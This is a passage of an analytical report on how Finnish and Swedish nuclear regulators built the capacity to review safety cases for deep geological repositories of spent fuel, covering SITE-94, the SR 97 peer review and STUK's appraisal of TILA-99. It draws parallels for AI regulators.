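# How the Finnish and Swedish nuclear regulators built the capacity to review repository safety cases, and what it suggests for AI regulators

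## What the regulators must judge, and why the companies know more

Spent nuclear fuel is uranium fuel that a reactor can no longer use. It stays dangerous for longer than any human institution has lasted, and most countries that have it keep it in temporary storage while they look for a permanent solution. Finland and Sweden have made the most progress, with plans to seal the fuel in copper and bury it in old, hard rock. On 22 October 2026 the Finnish Government granted the world's first operating licence for such a repository, at Olkiluoto on the west coast. The Swedish Government licensed one at Forsmark, north of Stockholm, in January 2022.

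In both countries the power companies must work out how to dispose of their nuclear waste, and they do this through a company they own for the purpose, Posiva in Finland and SKB (the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company) in Sweden. A state authority then judges whether the company's evidence is good enough. In Finland this is STUK, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority. In Sweden it is SSM, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, which the state formed in July 2008 by merging its nuclear power inspectorate, SKI, with its radiation protection institute, SSI. Both authorities are small, and the companies have worked on little besides disposal for decades. Governments that want to check AI developers' safety claims are in a comparable position, but they have been at it for far less time.

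### The KBS-3 design

Both repositories use KBS-3, a design that SKB developed. A plant above ground puts the spent fuel into a canister with a cast-iron core to carry the load and a copper shell to resist corrosion. In Finland the copper is 5 centimetres thick, and a canister for the two older Olkiluoto reactors is 4.75 metres long and weighs 24.5 tonnes, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*, a Spanish news report that draws on Posiva's data sheet. A lift takes the canister down to about 430 metres in Finland and about 500 metres in Sweden, and the canister then goes into a vertical hole in the rock.

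Blocks of bentonite clay fill the space around the canister. Groundwater makes the clay swell, which closes the gap between canister and rock. The clay keeps water away from the copper, cushions the canister if the rock shifts, and holds back radioactive substances if the canister leaks. The rock is the third barrier. It keeps the fuel away from people and gives the copper and clay stable surroundings, according to *Sweden’s Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention* (Regeringskansliet, 2024), the Swedish Government's report to the other parties to a treaty on waste safety. Once all the canisters in a tunnel are in place, the operator fills the tunnel with clay too. Finland expects to bury about 3,300 canisters this way and Sweden about 6,000.

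Jaakko Leino, who heads waste regulation at STUK, said in August 2026 that safety does not depend on any single structure or material, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax (*O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume*, 2026). This makes the design more forgiving but harder to review. A reviewer cannot approve the copper, the clay and the rock separately, because a weakness in one changes the conditions for the others. For instance, if flowing water washes clay out of a hole, more of the substances that corrode copper can reach the canister.

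Swedish rules require passive safety, which means that a repository must need no maintenance or monitoring after closure. The company's responsibility also ends, leaving the public to deal with any problems the regulator missed. Since 2020, Swedish law has stated explicitly that the state is ultimately responsible for a closed repository and its contents, as SSM (2023) explained in a self-assessment for an international review. In Finland, too, the state takes over the fuel once Posiva has sealed the tunnels.

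### What a safety case contains, and why nobody can test it

A safety case is the structured argument, with its evidence, that a facility will be safe. For a repository, most of the difficulty lies in the time after closure. The case includes a safety assessment, a set of calculations that estimate how the repository will change and what radiation dose or risk will result. SKB filed its post-closure safety case, SR-Site, with its licence application in March 2011, and Posiva filed TURVA-2012 with its application to build in December 2012. *Regulatory Review and Assessment of the 2012 Construction License Application* (Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen, 2014), a paper by three STUK officials, describes TURVA-2012 as a synthesis report, ten main reports and several supporting ones. TURVA-2012 was the most extensive part of Posiva's application, which also covered the risk of accidents during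 operation, quality management, security and safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material.

Each step in the calculations uses the results of the one before. Modellers first work out how conditions around the canisters will develop as the fuel warms the clay and rock, water seeps back in, the clay swells and presses on the canisters, and the groundwater chemistry changes. From this they estimate whether and when the copper will corrode through or a movement of the rock will break a canister. For the canisters that fail, they follow the radioactive substances through the clay and along fractures in the rock to the surface, and from there through water, soil and food to a person. An optimistic assumption near the start, such as how slowly corrosive sulphide reaches the copper, lowers every later number, and a reader who sees only the final dose would not notice it.

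The fuel's radiation falls to about the level of natural uranium ore after 100,000 years, according to *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*, a Romanian news report from Antena 3. STUK assessed safety over at least that period and up to a million years, according to *Finlandia*, an item on the news aggregator Head Topics. SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö, near Oskarshamn, opened in 1995, and its three decades of experiments amount to 0.03 per cent of 100,000 years. The companies can test their machinery, and early in 2025 Posiva completed a trial in which it sealed four full-size canisters containing non-radioactive copies of fuel elements. Such a trial can expose a bad weld, but both companies have to extrapolate from short experiments, models and the geological history of the site to predict how the weld will hold up after an ice age.

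There was also no earlier repository to compare with. *Regulatory Challenges in the Licensing of a Spent Nuclear Fuel Repository* (Anderberg 2014), written at SSM during its review, pointed out that every deep site is unique, that nobody had yet excavated at Forsmark, and that there was no proven technology to support the decision. SKB therefore had to show that its system was probably feasible and would probably meet the requirements. SSM had to sort the remaining uncertainties into those critical to the Government's decision and those that could wait for a later step.

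Limited experience also affected STUK's own rules. STUK had detailed regulations for matters such as the operation of the encapsulation plant, but Heinonen and colleagues noted that there was not yet enough experience to write detailed requirements for safety after closure. Reviewers therefore could not assess the most important part of the application simply by checking it against detailed rules.

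### Who proves, who advises, who licenses

In both countries the implementer (the company that must build the repository and prove it safe) makes the safety case, the regulator reviews it and advises, and the national government grants the licence. In Sweden, the Land and Environment Court also assesses the project in open hearings under the Environmental Code, while SSM assesses it under the Act on Nuclear Activities. The regulators start work long before an application arrives. SKB has submitted a research programme for review every three years since 1986, and STUK reviews Posiva's plans every three years.

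| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | Government decides; the municipality can veto, and Parliament can refuse to ratify (2000–2001) | Comes together with the licence; the municipality can veto, with an exception for projects of the utmost national importance |
| Licence to build | Government, after STUK's statement (2015) | Government, after statements from SSM and the court (January 2022) |
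| Construction | STUK reviews and approves in steps | SSM must first approve a preliminary safety report |
| Operation | Government grants a second licence (October 2026); STUK must then confirm readiness | SSM must approve updated safety reports before trial and routine operation |
| Effect of a negative opinion | The Government cannot grant the operating licence | The Government may weigh it as a recommendation, but SSM can withhold every later approval |

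The Finnish Government can grant an operating licence only if STUK supports it, as STUK explained in December 2025 in *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*. SSM's statement on a licence application carries less formal force. In January 2018 SSM recommended approval, while the court wanted more documentation on the copper canisters. The Swedish Government had SKB supply more evidence and granted the licences four years later. SSM can still block the project after licensing, because SKB may not start building or operating until SSM has approved the safety report for that stage.

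The Finnish steps are about to change, because Parliament has adopted a new Nuclear Energy Act (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). Under the bill, the government licence would no longer deal in detail with technical safety questions, which STUK and the ministry would handle as separate matters, according to the committee report (Eduskunta, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp*, 2026). More of the safety judgement would then rest with the regulator alone. STUK has drafted 24 new regulations to accompany the Act, including one on the long-term safety of disposal, and gave the start of 2027 as the date when both the Act and the regulations should take effect (STUK, *Säteilyturvakeskuksen ydinenergian käyttöä koskevat määräykset ovat lausuttavina Lausuntopalvelussa*, 2026).

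### The gap in resources

The companies know more because the law requires whoever produces the waste to find the solution, which leaves them with the laboratories, the borehole data and most of the specialists. Besides Äspö, SKB has run a laboratory for sealing canisters since 1998 and a test facility for bentonite since 2007. Clab, its central store for spent fuel, had around 100 staff in 2024. SKB plans its work up to about 2090 and has a programme for passing knowledge from retiring employees to new ones. Posiva has not disclosed what its repository cost, but ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports an estimate of about €1 billion, for construction that took more than twenty years.

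SSM had 295 employees in January 2024, and they also oversee reactors, hospitals and every other use of radiation in Sweden. About SEK 565 million was budgeted for SSM in 2023, of which SEK 70 million (some €6 million) went to final disposal, a heading that includes licensing, financial control and reactor decommissioning. In 2014, SSM had 40 to 50 of its own staff available to review SKB's application, including a core of about 15. STUK has about 350 staff for its whole remit, according to *Finland*, an undated European Commission country profile. Its review of Posiva's construction application took around 13 person-years in 2013. According to Head Topics, STUK has put more than 250 person-years into the project since 2000, which is roughly ten a year.

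These numbers do not measure the same thing. Most of the billion euros presumably went on rock excavation and machinery, and the staff at Clab look after fuel pools, so neither figure shows how many people write a safety case. A count of specialists on each side would be a better measure. Still, the regulator had a core of 15 reviewers, while the company had three laboratories and some thirty years of work on a single design, and the missing figures are very unlikely to reverse that imbalance.

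A review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that sets nuclear safety standards, visited Sweden in November 2022. It regarded SSM as competent and independent, but saw the country's main challenge as a shortage of qualified SSM staff in certain key areas, including review and assessment and the oversight of waste disposal. Staff turnover was 17 per cent that year and 14 per cent in 2023. Sweden also has no technical support organisation, the standing public institute that does technical analysis for the regulator in some other countries, though the Government has asked an agency to investigate creating one.

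How much of this gap a regulator needs to close is debatable. The company bears the burden of proof, and finding the weak points in an argument takes fewer people than building it, so 15 good reviewers may be enough. But a safety assessment contains thousands of choices, and a reviewer who has never made such choices will struggle to see which of them could have been made differently. Both regulators funded more than document review, which suggests they accepted this second point.

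### Review capacity and the rule on bought advice

From here on, "review capacity" means the resources that let a regulator judge a safety case for itself. STUK and SSM built theirs from their own staff, external experts, their own research and independent modelling.

The regulator's staff decide what to examine and judge what the findings mean. The regulator also pays external experts, who are researchers or consultants, to review parts of a safety case. SSM had hired nearly 40 by 2014, most of them from abroad. It screened all of them, and its own staff, for past work connected with SKB. Sweden is a small country and SKB has funded much of the field, so this screening is probably why some of the experts came from abroad.

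Research prepares reviewers for applications that are still years away. SSM spends about SEK 12 million a year on waste research. The money comes from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which collects fees from the nuclear companies and also funds SKB. Some of SSM's research is international. In DECOVALEX, teams from several countries compare their models of how heat, water, stress and chemistry interact in rock, and BIOPROTA addresses uncertainties about what happens when radioactive substances reach the surface environment. STUK signed agreements with VTT, Finland's state technical research centre, and several international experts for independent modelling, meaning calculations made by or for the regulator to check or challenge the company's own.

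When a regulator buys so much expertise from outside, it can be unclear who is judging. The IAEA addresses this in GSR Part 1, its general safety requirements for national regulators, and in GSG-4, a guide on the use of external experts. A regulator may obtain outside advice wherever it needs it, but it remains responsible for its decisions. It must keep enough competence of its own to make informed decisions and to assess both the advice and the applicant's material. SSM bases its requirements mainly on IAEA standards, and IAEA teams check national practice against those standards, as they did at STUK in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Finland* (2022).

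The rule sets a minimum for the in-house group, though not as a number. A regulator doesn't need its own corrosion laboratory, but it needs someone who can read the work of two corrosion specialists who disagree and explain which one the decision should rely on. In Finland, VTT and the foreign experts could run the models, but the safety evaluation that went to the Government had to be STUK's own.

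## Swedish regulators make their own safety assessments, late 1970s to 2001

### Judging KBS without their own calculations

A new Swedish law barred power companies from starting up another reactor until they had shown that they could take care of its waste in an absolutely safe way. To show this, the companies launched the Nuclear Fuel Safety Project (KBS, its Swedish initials) in December 1976. According to *Swedish nuclear waste efforts*, a summary of the project's reports, the project involved 450 experts and 70 institutions, produced 120 technical reports and cost the companies US$15 million. The first report, KBS-1, came out in late 1977 and dealt with the highly radioactive residue from reprocessed fuel, melted into glass. KBS-2 followed in 1978 and dealt with fuel buried whole, according to a KBS booklet on the two reports. KBS-3, the design that Finland and Sweden still use, dates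 from 1983.

Some of the early outside scrutiny came from the United States, in the National Research Council's *A review of the Swedish KBS-II plan*. The review concentrated on two of the companies' conclusions, on which most of the others depended. The first was that a copper canister packed in bentonite would stay intact under the expected physical and chemical conditions. The second was that Sweden had a site with enough suitable rock, and that the rock and its groundwater would stay suitable.

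Foreign scientists could check the reasoning behind those claims, but the Swedish authorities apparently had no calculation of their own to compare with the companies' figures. SKI, the nuclear inspectorate, later traced its ability to make one to a project it finished in 1991. This suggests that when the Government concluded, after the KBS-3 review, that safe final disposal of spent fuel was feasible in Sweden, SKI had not yet done a full safety assessment of its own.

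### Project-90

SKI's first attempt at its own safety assessment was Project-90, published in 1991. The project was meant to train staff and develop tools so that SKI could carry out such assessments, which it called performance assessments, without SKB. The project group defined a Process System made up of the repository, its barriers and every process that affects how radioactive substances move through the rock. It treated climate, earthquakes and human activity as external forces acting on that system. This division came up in a scenario project that SKI ran jointly with SKB, where permafrost was among the external forces. At this stage the regulator was therefore sharing methods with the company it would later judge, which SSM would have found hard to defend after SKB's application arrived.

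Consultants did much of the calculating. Worgan and Robinson, of the British firm Intera, reported on the near field (the canister, the clay and the rock right next to them) in *Project-90 Near-field calculations using CALIBRE* (1992). Radiation from the fuel splits water and produces oxidants, and several radioactive substances dissolve far more easily under oxidising conditions. Worgan and Robinson calculated how far the oxidising zone would spread from a failed canister. In most of their cases its edge, the redox front, moved through the clay and into the rock, where it effectively stopped.

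Two lessons from the project shaped SKI's next one. The canister mattered a great deal, so SKI needed to study what makes canisters fail and when. SKI also had no experience handling data from a real site, and SKB was about to start choosing sites.

### SITE-94: a pretend repository under a real island

SKI began SITE-94 in August 1992, finished the main work in 1995 and spent 1996 on integration and reporting. SKI's *Deep Repository Performance Assessment Project* (1997) is the summary report. The core group of eight people from SKI's nuclear waste office divided up the work on geology, groundwater, chemistry, the canister and the movement of radioactive substances. Three outside advisers and many Swedish and foreign consultants supported them, and the consultants wrote most of the more than forty background reports. By the time the summary appeared, two of the eight, including the first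 project manager, had moved to consulting firms.

The group placed an imaginary KBS-3 repository under Äspö, the island where SKB was building its underground laboratory. It used only what SKB had learned from the surface and boreholes between 1986 and 1990, including 14 deep holes, and ignored what SKB had since seen in the tunnels. A regulator reviewing a choice between sites would have only this kind of information. Nobody planned a repository at Äspö, and SKI did not intend to judge whether the site was safe.

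SKI divided the assessment into four steps, which its specialists worked on in parallel.

| Step | What SKI did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system | Drew a diagram of 161 features, events and processes, joined by 668 influences | Gave gas, microbes and the long-term chemistry of the clay little attention |
| Choose possible futures | Set up a reference case without outside change and a central scenario with 130,000 years of climate | Selected eight further scenarios and calculated none; excluded human intrusion |
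| Model how the repository changes | Ran separate models of rock stress, groundwater, chemistry and the canister | Did not link rock stress to water flow |
| Calculate releases and doses | Ran 35 cases for the near field and 29 that continued to the surface | Followed a single canister; ran one full case for an ice age |

Specialist groups, which SKI called Clearing Houses, each took charge of an area such as chemistry or groundwater. A flowchart showed what information each group owed the others and who was responsible for each box and line of the big diagram. These assignments mattered because the barriers depend on one another. If nobody is responsible for how groundwater chemistry affects the clay, the chemists and clay specialists can assume different groundwater compositions without anyone noticing.

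### From borehole to dose

Interpreting the site took more effort than any other part of the work, and SKI's dependence on SKB was clear early on. The geologists wanted to start from raw observations, but SKB's database held most of its data only in processed form. SKI then re-evaluated all the borehole tests of how easily water flows through the rock. SKB had interpreted the tests with a classical method, while SKI used a newer one that allows water to spread from the borehole in more varied ways. SKI's values were several orders of magnitude higher than SKB's for the same tests.

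A reviewer who reads only SKB's reports sees one number for each test and perhaps an error margin. SKI could now see that the choice of method affected the results far more than such a margin would likely suggest. This did not show that SKB was wrong, because nobody had an independent measurement to settle the matter.

SKI's three-dimensional map of the fractures was closer to SKB's. It contained 52 fracture zones, and SKI found that its main structures agreed with those in SKB's map and in a third map by SKN, the former National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel. SKI's map showed more fractures, partly because of better visualisation software. However, about a third of the places where water flowed into the boreholes lay outside the zones of crushed rock on which SKI had based its map. Boreholes drilled from the surface also tend to miss steep fractures, so three teams using the same boreholes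 are likely to miss the same ones.

The number of canisters that would fit at Äspö depended on the mapped positions of the major fracture zones and the safety margin between them and the tunnels. With no margin, the rock had room for about 380 canisters. A margin of 10 metres cut this to 160, and the 100 metres suggested in SKB's KBS-3 study ruled Äspö out. SKI acknowledged that the existing guidelines on these margins were arbitrary and concluded that they needed a better basis in safety calculations.

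For the groundwater SKI built two detailed models. One represents individual fractures and the other treats the rock as a continuous material whose conductivity varies at random. Both predict how well the rock holds radioactive substances back, which SKI found it could describe mostly with a single quantity, the F-ratio:

F = a × L / q

Here a is the area of rock surface that flowing water touches per volume of rock, L is the path length and q is the flow rate through a unit area of rock. Water that moves slowly along a long path and touches a lot of rock gives up more of what it carries, so a high F means a good barrier. In SKI's detailed models, water took from a few years to more than 10,000 years to reach the surface, depending on the canister position it started from, and F varied by several orders of magnitude. Some paths had essentially no barrier effect. SKI regarded this variation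 as a property of the site that more drilling would describe better but not remove.

The dose calculations could not use these models directly. SKI's modellers released particles at each canister position, followed them through about thirty versions of the site, and then replaced each result with an equivalent one-dimensional path that a simpler computer code could handle. According to *Abstraction of information in repository performance assessments* (1995), a conference paper on the project, this kind of simplification is unavoidable, so the choices always need scrutiny and the judgements need updating.

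The last step was to estimate people's exposure. SSI, the radiation protection institute, supplied a simple model for this, in which a well on Äspö gives about 100 people their drinking and irrigation water. SKI made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that everything the rock released would end up in the well.

### What SKI found

In most calculations SKI assumed that the canister failed after 1,000 years, which is very early for a canister meant to last at least 100,000. That assumption let SKI see what the other barriers did. The clay contributed most. When SKI assumed that the clay had cracked and no longer sealed the canister, the peak dose potential from iodine-129 rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Iodine and chlorine-36 hardly stick to rock and passed through it almost unhindered even in the standard case. Radium-226 does stick, and its level was several orders of magnitude lower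 at the surface than where it left the clay.

Oxygen had the largest effect. With oxidising conditions throughout the near field, the release of technetium-99 rose more than ten-thousandfold. SKI's climate scenario included two ice sheets, each one to two kilometres thick, peaking about 60,000 and 110,000 years from now. In its regional model, oxygen-rich meltwater could reach the repository as the ice advanced. In the one ice-age case that SKI modelled all the way to the surface, doses rose by several orders of magnitude. That case was crude because it assumed oxidising water everywhere and the codes could not handle conditions that change over time.

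SKI also found that a canister helps a lot if it lasts 100,000 years or more, because the short-lived substances decay inside it and the fuel dissolves more slowly after it fails. Lasting somewhat longer than 1,000 years adds little or nothing, a pattern that a reader of SKB's results alone might have missed. An argument that a canister will "probably last tens of thousands of years" therefore supports safety less than it seems to.

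SKI warned that its calculated doses were not predictions and should not be compared with regulatory targets, because its model of the surface environment was too simple. It still compared them, and concluded that in most variants of the reference case many canisters would have to fail before 100,000 years for the total dose to approach the targets. If the clay had degraded and the rock was a poor barrier, probably no more than one or two failures would be acceptable. SKI judged that combination very unlikely before the next ice age. It saw no reason to change the Government's earlier conclusion and regarded KBS-3 as a realistic main alternative for SKB to develop, though important uncertainties remained, particularly about the canister.

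### Why assess a repository you will never own

The argument for a regulator making its own safety assessments rests on the borehole tests. SKI learned what choices an assessment involves by having to make them. It can be hard to ask why a company used one method to interpret a test if you don't know that another method gives an answer a thousand times higher.

The timing also helped, because SKB expected to begin surface investigations at two sites around 1998 and SKI could still influence how it collected data. SKI commented on how SKB documented samples and recorded positions, on its geological naming, and on which chemical sampling procedures had proved useful. Carelessly recorded data may be impossible to use later, and SKI noted that this wastes information that was difficult and expensive to get. Such advice also helps the implementer, but it comes too late if reviewers give it after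 the application has arrived.

For the review itself, SKI said it could draw on trained staff, a set of tested computer codes and internal procedures for organising the work. It expected to use its diagram and flowchart to examine SKB's future reports in a structured way, and it planned to present its evaluation of a formal submission in roughly the same order as SITE-94. It thought it would not have to repeat many of the exercises, even for another site. The flowchart had already exposed a gap in SKI's own work, as SKI never updated it for the climate scenario and the calculations for that scenario were patchy.

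SITE-94 could not show SKI whether SKB would manufacture canisters well, because there was no final canister design and SKI left manufacturing and installation faults out of its scope. SKI could not check its predictions either. In 1990 it had published joint Swiss-Swedish guidance that urged the validation of all models used for repository assessments, as the IAEA noted in an overview of national rules. SITE-94 showed how difficult that was. The data from Äspö could not settle which of SKI's two groundwater models was right, so SKI had to carry both through the rest of the assessment. Two models that agree, or a regulator and a company that agree, may also share the same mistake, and in this case they relied on data from the same boreholes.

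A regulator that has assessed a design, found it promising and helped improve the data collection may also gain a stake in the design and find it harder to reject later, a risk the SITE-94 summary does not discuss. SKI reduced this risk somewhat by having outsiders review its work. Through the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), the OECD's agency for nuclear cooperation, it invited specialists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada to examine SITE-94 for several months and meet its staff in Stockholm. One came from UK Nirex, Britain's waste disposal company. The specialists wrote their report, the NEA's *The SKI SITE-94 Project*, for SKI's staff, who thus had their own work reviewed some years before they had to run a review themselves.

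Midway through the licence review, Anderberg listed these pilot assessments among the activities that had given SSM its knowledge, along with reviewing SKB's research programmes, following the siting and doing independent research. He did not try to separate their effects, which would be difficult. But SSM judged its knowledge to be strongest on safety after closure, the subject of the pilot assessments.

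### Research for the regulator, and research on judgement

Between assessments, SKI and SSI commissioned research on the questions left open, much of it from consultants and universities in Sweden and abroad. For SITE-94, SKI paid for literature studies of copper corrosion, a computer model of how fast groundwater chemicals corrode a canister, studies of how rock fractures spread under load, and a model of how ice sheets drive groundwater across Scandinavia. SSI covered the surface environment and doses to people.

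Some later topics came from the list of things SITE-94 had neglected. One was colloids, particles small enough to stay suspended in groundwater, which can carry radioactive substances past rock that would otherwise hold them back. Wickham, Bennett and Higgo (2000), in *Evaluation of Colloid Transport Issues and Recommendations for SKI Performance Assessments*, reviewed the subject for SKI and recommended how its assessments should treat it. SKI also provided the seed money for an NEA project comparing safety assessments, and the NEA planned to make regulatory review a main theme of the next phase. SSM's research money now comes from the Nuclear Waste Fund, into which reactor owners have paid fees since the early 1980s. Finland later chose a different arrangement, a levy for a publicly run research programme.

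Most of this research concerned copper, clay or rock. In the late 1990s SKI also commissioned a study of how experts use judgement to fill gaps in every part of a safety case. *Expert Judgement in Performance Assessment* (Wilmot and Galson, 2000) reports this study, a pilot by the British consultancy Galson Sciences. SKI wanted the study for three reasons. It had to be able to tell SKB what it expected, it needed a systematic way to evaluate SKB's judgements, and the public was becoming more involved in the siting, so both SKI and SKB would have to explain such judgements to people outside the field.

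Wilmot and Galson sorted judgements by why experts make them. Some replace data that would cost too much or take too long to collect, such as how strongly a substance sticks to a particular rock. Others are about how to carry out the assessment, such as whether to model groundwater as flowing through a network of fractures or a continuous material, and often can't be avoided. For the first kind, they said the regulator should check both whether the value is reasonable and whether the company was justified in relying on judgement instead of running an experiment. The second check depends on how much the experiment would reduce the uncertainty, relative to its cost.

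They also sorted judgements by how experts make them. An individual may decide alone during daily work, a group may decide together and keep minutes, as the Clearing Houses in SITE-94 did, or a facilitator may formally question specialists and record their answers, which is called expert elicitation. Individual judgements are the hardest to trace. Experienced staff may know a subject so well that they no longer notice they are making a judgement, and inexperienced staff may not see that one is important. Judgements that nobody writes down at the time are difficult to reconstruct later, especially those about modelling assumptions. Data values usually sit in a database that can include their source, but the reviewer depends on the developer to list a model's assumptions.

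The study recommended a trial elicitation, guidance on peer review and quality assurance, and a survey of ways to document decisions. It was a pilot that produced a classification and a research plan, neither of which SKI had yet tried on a real safety case. Still, the advice is practical for a small team, which can look first at judgements that have a large effect on the result, that an experiment could have replaced, and that nobody recorded.

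### An invited panel reads SR 97

In 1996 the Government decided that SKB had to assess the long-term safety of a repository before it could drill at sites in at least two municipalities. SKB responded by producing SR 97, its first full safety assessment in more than a decade, which applied the KBS-3 design to geological data from three places in Sweden. The municipalities that might host a repository also wanted the authorities and the Government to endorse the concept again. SKI, with SSI's agreement, asked the NEA to organise an international review to inform the authorities' own review.

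The NEA's *An International Peer Review of Safety Report 97* (2000) is the report of a panel that the NEA chose from implementers, regulators and independent organisations in several countries. SKI drafted the terms of reference and settled them with the NEA. The panel was to assess SKB's strategy for demonstrating safety, its methods, and whether the design was technically feasible. The Swedish authorities, not the panel, were to judge whether the repository was safe, whether SR 97 complied with Swedish regulations, and whether any site was acceptable.

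The panel worked from December 1999 to May 2000, with at least two members examining each major part of SR 97. It sent SKB more than 200 questions at the end of January and three further sets in February. SKB answered in writing or at a workshop in Stockholm that began on 29 February. Panel members also visited SKB's laboratories. Neither SKI nor SKB checked the panel's report before publication, so the panel was responsible for any factual errors.

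The panel concluded that no issue needed resolving before SKB moved on to investigating sites, but it criticised how SKB had built its argument. SKB had not formally justified its choice of scenarios or documented its models well enough to show how the science entered the calculations. Readers could not always trace why SKB had labelled a value "realistic" or "pessimistic", the kind of unrecorded judgement that Wilmot and Galson had warned about a few months earlier. The panel also could not find a clear link between the results and SKB's criteria for investigating sites. It recommended more frequent safety assessments, partly so that SKB's staff would keep the skills needed to make them.

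One of the panel's findings applied to the regulators. SKB had calculated risk using its own interpretation of SSI's regulations, which had only just been issued, and SKI's, which were still unfinished. The panel thought it was unclear what the result meant, both statistically and for compliance, and advised the authorities to explain how they defined risk and what they expected. SKB would have found it awkward to say this so plainly to the authorities that would judge its application, and SKI's staff may not have noticed that their rules were unclear.

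The panel pointed out that the design requires oxygen-free groundwater at repository depth, and that SKB needed to document better all the processes that could upset this. SKI already knew from SITE-94 that losing these oxygen-free conditions could raise the release of technetium more than ten-thousandfold. An outside panel can spot a missing argument within six months, but the regulator needs calculations, its own or somebody else's, to find out how much that argument matters.

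SKI had the report translated into Swedish and published the translation in November 2000 as the NEA's *Internationell fristående expertgranskning av Säkerhetsrapport 97*. SKI and SSI also wrote their own assessment, *SKI's and SSI's joint review of SKB's safety assessment report SR 97*. They examined compliance with the safety and radiation protection requirements, which the panel had been told not to review, and whether SR 97 was a good enough basis for the site investigations.

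## Finland's early reviews and its publicly run research programmes, 1983 to 2026

### Three reviews on a fixed timetable

In 1983 the Finnish Government gave the power companies a timetable for disposing of spent fuel. They were to report progress in 1985 and 1992, be ready to choose a site by the end of 2000 and to apply for a construction licence by the end of 2010, and start disposal from 2020. Teollisuuden Voima, which owns the Olkiluoto reactors, did the early work, and Posiva took over in 1996.

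The companies published summary reports on the design, the safety and the choice of site in 1985, 1992 and 1996. STUK reviewed each round, in 1987, 1994 and 1997 according to Heinonen and colleagues. Ruokola (2000) writes in the introduction to *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility*, the volume that contains STUK's next review, that neither STUK nor an IAEA expert team in 1993 questioned whether the programme should continue. Ruokola does not say there what STUK asked the companies to change, so it is hard to tell how demanding the early reviews were.

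SKI in Sweden was producing Project-90 and SITE-94 in the same years. STUK apparently produced nothing comparable, judging by its advisers, who in 1999 were still recommending that it build up parts of an independent assessment capability.

### Ten foreign experts read TILA-99

In May 1999 Posiva applied for a decision in principle on a repository at Olkiluoto. The Government could approve it if disposal benefited Finnish society overall, the host municipality was in favour, and nothing suggested that Posiva could not build a safe facility there. In June the Ministry of Trade and Industry asked STUK for a preliminary safety appraisal. The Government's safety requirements for spent fuel were only three months old, and STUK filled in some of the detail from a guide it was still writing.

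STUK engaged ten specialists to read Posiva's safety reports. Five worked in Britain, three in Sweden, one in the United States and one in Canada. Eight were at consulting firms and two at universities. They wrote nine separate reports on subjects such as rock mechanics, groundwater chemistry and the clay, and met at STUK on 9 and 10 September 1999 to agree on a common opinion.

The experts recommended that the Government approve the application. The design followed KBS-3, which researchers had studied for almost two decades without finding a major problem, and the experts thought Posiva's documents were in line with the best international practice. Most of their criticism concerned TILA-99, the safety assessment supporting the application, which the state research centre VTT had made for Posiva.

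VTT's modellers had mostly calculated "what if" cases, such as a canister with a small hole or one that disappears. The experts wanted cases based on what could happen in the rock. In the poor-clay case, for example, the modellers had mainly changed the volume of water in which escaping substances mix. They had not worked out how much sooner the copper might fail behind degraded clay, which the experts considered the critical question. The experts concluded that this way of choosing scenarios would not be good enough for a construction licence.

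They also objected to two assumptions that made the results look better. Posiva intended to avoid deposition holes crossed by fractures that carry a lot of water, and VTT had counted this in favour of safety. The experts accepted it as a building practice but not as an argument for safety, because a fracture's properties may change during an ice age. VTT had also assumed that a well would dilute the releases about ten times more than SKI had assumed in SITE-94, which lowers the calculated dose from the well by roughly the same factor. STUK's advisers could therefore compare Posiva's figure with one from the Swedish regulator's own assessment.

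Some of the opinion concerned STUK itself. Finnish rules required calculations that overestimate the likely dose, and VTT had applied this requirement vigorously. The experts warned that when a modeller chooses pessimistic values everywhere, nobody can see which barriers safety depends on. They suggested describing the likely development of the repository first and adding a safety margin afterwards. They also asked STUK to decide how it would judge the risk of people drilling into the repository, and which measures of safety made sense beyond about 10,000 years.

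The experts attached deadlines to their requests:

- Before choosing where to dig, Posiva should show that a repository would fit into the rock at Olkiluoto, and at least two independent groups should reinterpret the data on its fractures.
- By 2010 it should have a much better safety assessment, with systematic scenarios, several failed canisters instead of one, and the effects of repeated ice ages.
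- In its work at the site it should measure the undisturbed groundwater before construction changed it, which nobody could do afterwards.

They proposed that STUK review Posiva's research every three or four years, as the Swedish authorities did with SKB's, and review interim safety analyses before the formal application.

### How STUK used the opinion

STUK published its appraisal in March 2000 with the common opinion as an appendix, and cited the experts' reports next to many of its own findings. Its list of weaknesses in TILA-99 largely matches theirs. VTT had followed a single canister, kept the rock's properties constant over time, left out badly degraded clay, and calculated doses only from a well. STUK wanted Posiva to fix these weaknesses during the roughly ten years of research that Posiva planned before the next application.

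STUK also made some rough estimates of its own. In one TILA-99 scenario, an earthquake after an ice age shears through canisters, and each broken canister gives the most exposed people a dose of 0.03 millisieverts a year. STUK estimated that one such movement might break up to some tens of canisters, for a total of about 2 millisieverts a year, twenty times the limit of 0.1. It argued that this was unlikely in a well-placed repository, so the dose multiplied by its probability would stay well below the limit. That requires a probability clearly under one in twenty. STUK thought the probability was that low, but also wrote that any estimate of it was highly uncertain. The argument was adequate for a preliminary decision, but would have been weak support for a licence to build.

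STUK concluded that the decision in principle was justified on safety grounds, but that Posiva had not yet demonstrated safety with the certainty a construction licence would need. One open problem was making the copper canisters, because the full-size prototypes had not reached the required quality. STUK asked the Government to tie its approval to further research, and the Government approved the project in December 2000.

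Parts of the statement read more like a case for the project than a review of it. STUK described disposal in bedrock as the option with the least uncertainty in Finland, advised against waiting for new reactor types, and warned that the expertise would be hard to recover if the work slowed down. Losing expertise was a fair concern for a small country, and it applied to STUK as much as to Posiva. But it also gave STUK a reason to want the project to continue, the kind of stake that SKI risked acquiring through SITE-94.

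### A research programme to keep experts available

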